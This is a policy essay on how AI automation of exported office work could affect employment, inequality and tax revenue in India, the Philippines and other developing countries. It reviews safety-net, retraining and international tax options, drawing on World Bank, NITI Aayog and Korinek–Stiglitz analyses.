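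The trend then changed. In *Structural changes in the employment structure of India in 2012-2020*, Sarkar and Torrejón Pérez (2023) found the fastest growth in high-paid jobs and in jobs just below the middle, a pattern they call "mid-upgrading". They found that routine occupations kept losing share in both towns and villages, but the lower middle grew because construction, shops and transport were taking on so many people. Technology can therefore shrink routine work without hollowing out the job market, as long as other work is expanding.

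Polarised jobs don't always make pay more unequal. *India*, a UNU-WIDER book chapter, examines urban workers outside farming from 1983 to 2017. Earnings inequality among them rose until 2004, stayed roughly level until 2011 and then fell. The chapter rules out polarised earnings as the explanation for the rise.

India's exported office jobs pay well above the middle of the country's income distribution. Mukherjea's 40 million taxpayers are equal to about 7 percent of the workforce, and most of them earn far more than the typical Indian. If programmers lost their jobs and became shop assistants, the upper end of the distribution would shrink and the lower end would grow. Ghose (2022) found that technology had added only modestly to India's income inequality, and that the main cause was the shift in the economy that came with services-led growth. Losing part of the services sector could even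 reduce inequality by making the better-off poorer, while leaving graduates with fewer chances to get ahead.

### The reassuring evidence comes from rich countries

The Indian government's main reply is in the Ministry of Finance's annual Economic Survey for 2025–26. Its AI chapter, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, says that early evidence has tempered the more extreme predictions about jobs. It cites Yale University research that found no clear disruption to the American labour market, and another study that found most Danish workers benefited from AI.

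This evidence has little bearing on India, because data from a country that buys services can miss job losses in the country that sells them. If an American insurer uses AI to replace a team in Bengaluru, no American loses a job, and the loss does not show up in a study of the American labour market.

The ministry's own analysis is less comforting than the studies it cites. The ministry examined employment in American professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025, controlling for wages, prices, interest rates and economic output. After December 2022, the same increase in output came with a smaller rise in employment in these industries than before. There was almost no such change in the rest of the private sector.

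The ministry also found a separate, positive link between the period after December 2022 and employment, and suggests that companies were hiring people to introduce AI. That interpretation is doubtful. In this kind of model, the positive estimate applies to an economy whose output measure is zero, so it has to be combined with the weaker response to growth:

9.409 − 0.938 × output measure

The size of these estimates suggests that the ministry measured output as the natural logarithm of GDP in billions of dollars. For the United States in about 2023, that figure is roughly 10.03, and the two parts cancel out almost exactly. The analysis therefore supports the view that the link between growth and jobs gradually weakened, but not that hiring surged. The ministry acknowledges that the analysis can't show that AI was the cause.

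The ministry also warns that AI risks "hollowing out India's core value proposition" in IT if the industry is slow to adapt, and that rapid adoption could displace workers faster than the economy can find them new jobs. Ashwani Rath, a technology entrepreneur, is more confident. He told The Federal that AI would restructure jobs without reducing their total number, though he worries about the speed of the change.

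### When a small industry matters a great deal

The World Bank is calm about this because the industries most exposed to AI employ few people in developing countries. Those industries' share of employment also rose between 2012 and 2023, while that of the least exposed industries fell. But nearly all of that growth came before generative AI could have affected it.

The World Bank also warns that small, concentrated losses can matter a great deal where few good jobs are being created. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. If they contributed the same share when the economy was growing by 5 percent a year, a halt in their growth would reduce that rate to about 4 percent. Other workers would feel the slowdown through lower tax revenue and fewer customers, even if AI could not do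 their jobs.

Some countries in the Middle East and North Africa have youth unemployment above 25 to 30 percent, concentrated among the educated. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to create jobs for these graduates by selling office services abroad. These countries have few such jobs to lose so far, but AI could prevent the industry from growing large enough to reduce graduate unemployment.

The Philippines has more at stake than India in proportion to its size. Its IT-BPM industry provides 2 to 4 percent of jobs, depending on the count. If each job supported three others, as the rough figure for Bengaluru suggests, between 8 and 16 percent of Philippine employment would depend on the industry, compared with about 4 percent in India. Nobody has measured this ratio in the Philippines, but the true share is probably towards the lower end because call-centre agents earn less than experienced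 engineers.

### Women, new graduates and first-generation professionals

In poorer countries, the jobs that AI could automate are often better than most of the alternatives. They tend to be formal, entry-level office jobs held disproportionately by women and young people, according to Human Resources Online's *Which jobs might be most at risk of being erased by AI*, which summarises the study by Gmyrek and colleagues. Clerical work helped bring large numbers of women into paid employment in rich countries, so the "white-collar bypass" that Gmyrek and colleagues fear could harm women more than men.

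Rituparna Patgiri, a sociologist at the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati, argues in Outlook India that women in Indian IT are concentrated in entry-level roles, so they would be among the first to lose work. She fears that families would then spend less on daughters' technical education and that more women would have to marry early. Her article is an opinion piece and offers no data on either effect. But employers have been cutting these entry-level jobs, and a woman who leaves paid work to look after a family may find it hard to return.

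Patgiri cites research by the anthropologist Carol Upadhya, who found that India's IT workers come largely from urban, middle-class families of high or middle caste. For many of them, a job at Infosys kept the family in the middle class rather than bringing it there, so the industry's reputation for creating first-generation professionals is somewhat overstated. Call centres may have recruited more widely, since some of their jobs require only secondary school and good English.

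First-generation graduates could still suffer most from each lost job. A programmer whose parents own a flat in Bengaluru can live at home while she looks for work or trains for something else. A farmer's son who borrowed to pay for an engineering degree has to repay the loan, and may have to take the first job he can find.

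## What can governments do?

Governments can support dismissed office workers at modest cost. They can't easily create other jobs that pay as well, or tax the foreign companies that gain when AI replaces those workers. India has so far put more effort into training than into income support, although American evaluations of retraining have had mixed results.

### Lost pay

Workers who lose their jobs still have rent and loans to pay, but in many developing countries formal social insurance does not cover 60 to 80 percent of workers, according to the World Bank. Policy Circle's *AI disruption*, an Indian commentary, says social protection covers barely a tenth of India's workforce, but gives no source.

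Office workers are better placed than most to get support after losing a job because they have contracts and payroll records. Indian law entitles a dismissed worker to 15 days' pay for each completed year of service, though it excludes managers. Americans have no general right to severance pay, but most states offer up to 26 weeks of unemployment insurance. The table compares the Indian rule with insurance that pays half the worker's salary for six months, roughly the American pattern before state caps on benefits.

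| Time in the job | Indian severance, in months of pay | Insurance, in months of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10 years | 5 | 3 |

An engineer with ten years' service could do better in India if her firm formally dismisses her rather than pressing her to resign, but a recent graduate does much worse there.

The World Bank wants benefits to follow workers from job to job through individual accounts. If a worker and her employer together saved 3 percent of her pay, the account would hold nearly two months' pay after five years, but only about 11 days' pay after one. Chile therefore combines individual accounts with a shared solidarity fund. Rwanda's EjoHeza, a savings scheme that people can use by phone, attracted 3 million savers in five years, many of them informal workers. But EjoHeza is for long-term saving, so its success doesn't show that such accounts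 can replace a lost wage.

The World Bank also wants support to expand automatically when, for example, unemployment claims in an occupation rise sharply. A dismissed call-centre agent would get short-term income, training and help finding work in one package. A similar system in Niger, which sends cash quickly during climate shocks, improved people's consumption and well-being. Office work is harder to monitor than climate shocks, because a country without unemployment insurance has no claims to count, and a firm that shrinks by hiring less produces none.

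### Who would qualify, and what would it cost?

Under the World Bank's plan, governments would first extend coverage among formal employees, large firms and online platforms. Subsidies would go first to the workers most at risk from AI and shrink as their new incomes grew. The Bank counts 43 million workers in businesses that are highly exposed to AI but poorly equipped to use it, and says this is about 10 percent of employment in low- and middle-income countries. The two figures can't both cover all those countries, since 10 percent of India's workforce alone is 60 million people.

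If governments gave priority to people who lose work because of AI, officials would have to identify the cause of each job loss. Even economists with detailed company data struggle to separate the effects of AI from those of weak demand, so a benefit for anyone who loses a job would be simpler and fairer.

The World Bank doesn't give a cost for its package, but we can estimate the cost of supporting Indian tech workers who lose their jobs. In NITI Aayog's worst case, India loses up to 2 million tech jobs in eight years, or an average of 250,000 a year. If each worker earned 600,000 rupees a year, paying them half their salary for six months would cost 37.5 billion rupees a year, about 0.01 percent of GDP. If three other workers earning 200,000 rupees a year lost their jobs for each tech worker, giving them the same support would double the total.

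A general safety net would cost far more. Lower-middle-income countries such as India spend an average of 3.7 percent of GDP on social protection, compared with 6.4 percent in upper-middle-income countries. The World Bank suggests redirecting subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing, which it estimates at 8 percent of global GDP. But most of that total is the estimated cost of damage such as pollution, which isn't money governments can spend elsewhere.

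Unemployment insurance would also miss many of the people AI has affected most so far. India's tech industry now hires about 200,000 fewer graduates a year than at its peak, and graduates who have never had a job can't claim. A guaranteed minimum income, which the World Bank mentions as one option, could reach them but would have to cover many other poor people too.

### Does retraining work?

Retraining takes workers' time as well as their money. Someone who gives up a job paying 400,000 rupees a year to train for one paying 500,000 needs four years in the new job to recover one year's lost pay.

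Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, reviews American programmes and finds little reason for confidence in retraining. In a randomised evaluation of a national programme, one-to-one job counselling raised employment and earnings, but training had no positive effect within 30 months. Another programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, helps people who lose jobs to foreign competition. Four years after losing their jobs, its participants still worked less and earned slightly less than similar people who hadn't taken part.

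More recent results are better. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares Americans who received publicly funded training with similar people who received only job-search help. Among workers from jobs highly exposed to AI, training added about $1,000 to quarterly earnings before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–24. Many of these workers had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks (Harvard Gazette, 2025), so they resemble call-centre agents more than senior programmers.

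Most of the improvement came from moving into jobs less exposed to AI. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. It also found that the gains came mainly from years when American employers were short of workers. The people who chose training may have been more motivated than those who didn't, which would make training look more effective than it was.

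The American results are a weak guide to what would happen in India, because graduates there already outnumber good jobs. Job counselling is a sensible first step because it costs little and worked in a randomised trial. Training makes most sense when an employer has a vacancy at the end of it.

### India's roadmap

India's main plan is the roadmap that NITI Aayog published in October 2025 in partnership with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG. Executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and the call-centre company Teleperformance advised on it. The roadmap covers tech and customer-service workers in every industry, so its totals are higher than Nasscom's.

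| Workers | 2023 | Worst case, 2031 | Best case, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |
| Total | 9.5–10.5 million | 7.8 million | 13.1 million |

NITI Aayog's assumptions suggest that foreign demand matters more than India's own response to AI, although NITI Aayog says that response will decide which future comes true. It expects IT services revenue to grow by 3 to 9 percent a year and revenue per worker by 5 to 8 percent. If revenue per worker grows by 6 percent a year, India would have about 6 million tech jobs in 2031 with revenue growth of 3 percent, and nearly 10 million with growth of 9 percent. Training could help Indian firms win some of that extra business, but NITI Aayog doesn't estimate how much.

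The roadmap's central proposal is an India AI Talent Mission, which would teach AI in schools and universities, attract researchers from abroad and retrain current tech workers. Much of it concerns elite research. India produces fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year, and NITI Aayog wants a special visa and better grants to bring researchers home.

These measures would do little for Aman, the roadmap's example of a junior support agent in Chennai, whose tasks AI can already do. NITI Aayog suggests he move up to a more senior support job. But if a team has 80 junior agents and 20 senior ones, training all the juniors doesn't create 80 senior posts.

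### What India had paid for by late 2026

NITI Aayog gave the talent mission no budget. The government has funded a separate programme, the IndiaAI Mission, with more than 103 billion rupees over five years, according to the Press Information Bureau. By October 2025 it had deployed 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Cheap computing power helps researchers and start-ups, but it doesn't replace the income of testers who lose their jobs.

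Training schemes are larger, but their results are hard to judge. Hindustan Times' *India's skills will protect jobs from AI* (2026), a report on a speech by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, says that Uttar Pradesh has trained more than 1.7 million young people since 2017 and that over 700,000 of them (about 41 percent) found jobs through campus placements. The figures don't show how many would have found work anyway. According to NITI Aayog, 1.86 million undergraduates enrolled in an online internship programme run with Microsoft, but few finished.

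A newer scheme with Amazon Web Services aims to train 160,000 young people, according to Organiser's *Scaling India's AI Talent Pool* (2026). Even if all of them finish, that is fewer than the number of graduate places the tech industry has lost each year.

Much of the rest was still only proposed. In August 2026 NITI Aayog called for more apprenticeships, better career guidance and training programmes linked to results, according to Business Today's *NITI Aayog calls for overhaul of India’s skilling system* (2026). Hindustan Times' *FM says govt to redouble focus on skilling youth* (2026) reported that in November the finance minister promised to "redouble" the government's focus on skills. The same month, Nasscom asked for a three-year scheme to help tech companies develop AI services and retrain employees, according to IANS's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in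 Budget 2027-28* (2026).

### The Philippine safety net

The Philippines already has a small unemployment benefit. Under the Social Security Act of 2018, people who lose their jobs involuntarily can receive half their insured pay for up to two months if they have contributed for at least 36 months. Contributions from earlier jobs count, which suits an industry where many people change employers. But an agent in her first two years of work gets nothing, and two months is a short time to learn a new occupation.

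The government's national AI strategy, which the Department of Trade and Industry launched in 2021 and updated in 2024, covers training as well as research and infrastructure. The department has also kept trying to attract new call centres. These may bring jobs to provincial cities, but they make the country more dependent on work that AI can increasingly do.

The Philippines could ask the industry to help pay for the transition. The World Bank suggests that large firms that gain from AI pay a fee towards retraining. A 1 percent levy on a call centre that charges $10 an hour would add 10 cents an hour, too little to make AI much more attractive to the client. A much larger levy could speed up job losses by pushing clients towards AI.

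### Using AI where workers are scarce

The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* advises governments to encourage AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. In exported office work, though, foreign clients mostly make that choice. AI that assists workers can also reduce hiring, as in the earlier example of a call centre that handled the same queries with 126 fewer agents.

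American tax law favors automation over hiring. According to research that the World Bank cites, American businesses pay less than 5 percent tax on automation equipment and software, but have paid an average of 25 percent in payroll and income taxes when they hire people for the same tasks. Only the United States can change this, and taxing the two equally would mainly protect American employees, since an insurer pays no American payroll tax on a supplier's programmers in Bengaluru.

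Governments have more control over their own clinics, schools and offices, where AI could do work that nobody does now. Governments are also among the largest buyers in most developing countries. The World Bank recommends offering smaller contracts that new firms can win, and India has already relaxed the turnover and experience rules for start-ups on its public purchasing website. An Indian supplier that lost an American client could build software for district hospitals instead, though probably at a much lower price.

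Helping small firms adopt AI could raise their output and pay. One simple obstacle is payment. Many online AI services require a bank card to buy software access, but only 8.5 percent of people in low-income countries had a debit card in 2024. Other firms need training. Microsoft and an Indian partner are helping 3,000 small firms adopt AI in a 60-day programme, according to Business Today's *Microsoft to help 3,000 Indian MSMEs adopt AI in 60 days* (2026). India's small businesses employ more than 110 million people, according to Policy Circle, so a programme of this size is useful mainly as a test.

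### Creating other middle-income jobs

Governments could also hire more people for work that AI can't do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz favour public spending on health, care for the elderly, education and infrastructure. Such spending creates jobs, including for people without degrees, and poorer families benefit from the services.

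If India created 200,000 health and care jobs a year at 400,000 rupees each, to match the fall in graduate hiring in tech, the first year's wages would cost 80 billion rupees, or about 0.02 percent of GDP. After ten years, the 2 million extra workers would cost about 0.2 percent of GDP a year, before training and equipment. India could afford this. Expanding nursing courses for the next group of students would be easier than retraining people in mid-career.

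Construction can absorb people faster, but few construction jobs pay as well as software jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz think poor countries can no longer rely on exporting cheap manufactured goods alone. India's factory subsidies have not raised manufacturing's share of GDP.

A government can instead subsidise hiring by private firms. Nasscom wants tax incentives for new jobs to cover higher salaries, according to Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026). But the government may pay for jobs that firms would have created anyway. If a subsidy raises a firm's hiring from 90 people to 100, the government pays for 100 jobs to get 10 more.

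### When the winners live abroad

All these policies need tax revenue, and automation may reduce it. Korinek and Stiglitz show how a technology can make the world richer and a whole country poorer. In their model, the world combines capital and labour:

output = capital^a × labour^(1−a)

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which automation raises. The developing country owns only labour, which it sells to the rest of the world through its exports. Suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 of labour, half of the labour is in the developing country, and automation raises *a* from 0.4 to 0.5.

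| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 132.0 | 141.4 | +9.5 |
| Developing country's income | 39.6 | 35.4 | −4.2 |
| Rest of the world's income | 92.4 | 106.1 | +13.7 |

If the winners and losers lived in the same country, its government could tax the winners' gain of 13.7, pay the losers 4.2 and leave everyone better off. Here the winners live abroad, so the developing country's government can't tax them.

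The American insurer's contract works the same way. With a fixed price 25 percent lower, India's income from the project falls by $850,000 a year. If India taxes income at 20 percent, its government loses $170,000 a year in tax revenue just as 20 engineers need help. The United States can tax the insurer's $750,000 gain.

The model doesn't prove that India will lose. It was published before ChatGPT, and it leaves out Indians who own companies or buy cheaper services. In the model, automation can also raise workers' income if capital is plentiful enough. When a is 0.4, a small increase in automation would help workers if the world had more than about 5.3 units of capital for each unit of labour, instead of two. Higher returns also encourage people to invest, which can raise wages in the long run, unless owners of land or other scarce resources take the gains. But that could take decades, and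 programmers who lose their jobs need an income in the meantime.

Korinek and Stiglitz want international rules that would let developing countries tax more of what technology companies earn from their citizens. A Brazilian tax of 10 percent on the $55 that the São Paulo accounting firm pays for foreign AI would raise $5.50, though the supplier might raise its price to cover the tax. Such a tax would not make up for lost exports, because when an American insurer replaces a team in Bengaluru with American AI, there is no sale in India to tax.

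Countries could instead use a formula to divide a multinational's worldwide profit. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a formula based only on sales would give little to poor countries. One that gave weight to employees would favour India at first, but India's share would shrink as companies replaced Indian staff with AI.

Digital taxes also provoke retaliation. India began taxing foreign companies' online advertising revenue in 2016 and a wider range of their online sales in 2020. It abolished the wider tax in 2024 and the advertising tax in 2025, amid pressure from the United States.

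In theory, direct transfers from rich countries would address the problem best, but Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that no global system exists to make them and that governments put their own citizens first. They argue that rich countries should still want to share the gains, because poor countries might otherwise turn against globalisation. That risk may not persuade American voters to compensate workers in Manila, since many of those voters want call-centre jobs brought home. The World Bank more modestly suggests cheap international finance for the initial cost of safety nets, with each country paying a larger share over time.

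Developing countries could also form a joint competition authority to stop AI companies from overcharging. Lower prices would help the São Paulo accounting firm keep more of its savings, but they would also make it cheaper for the American insurer to replace its team in Bengaluru.
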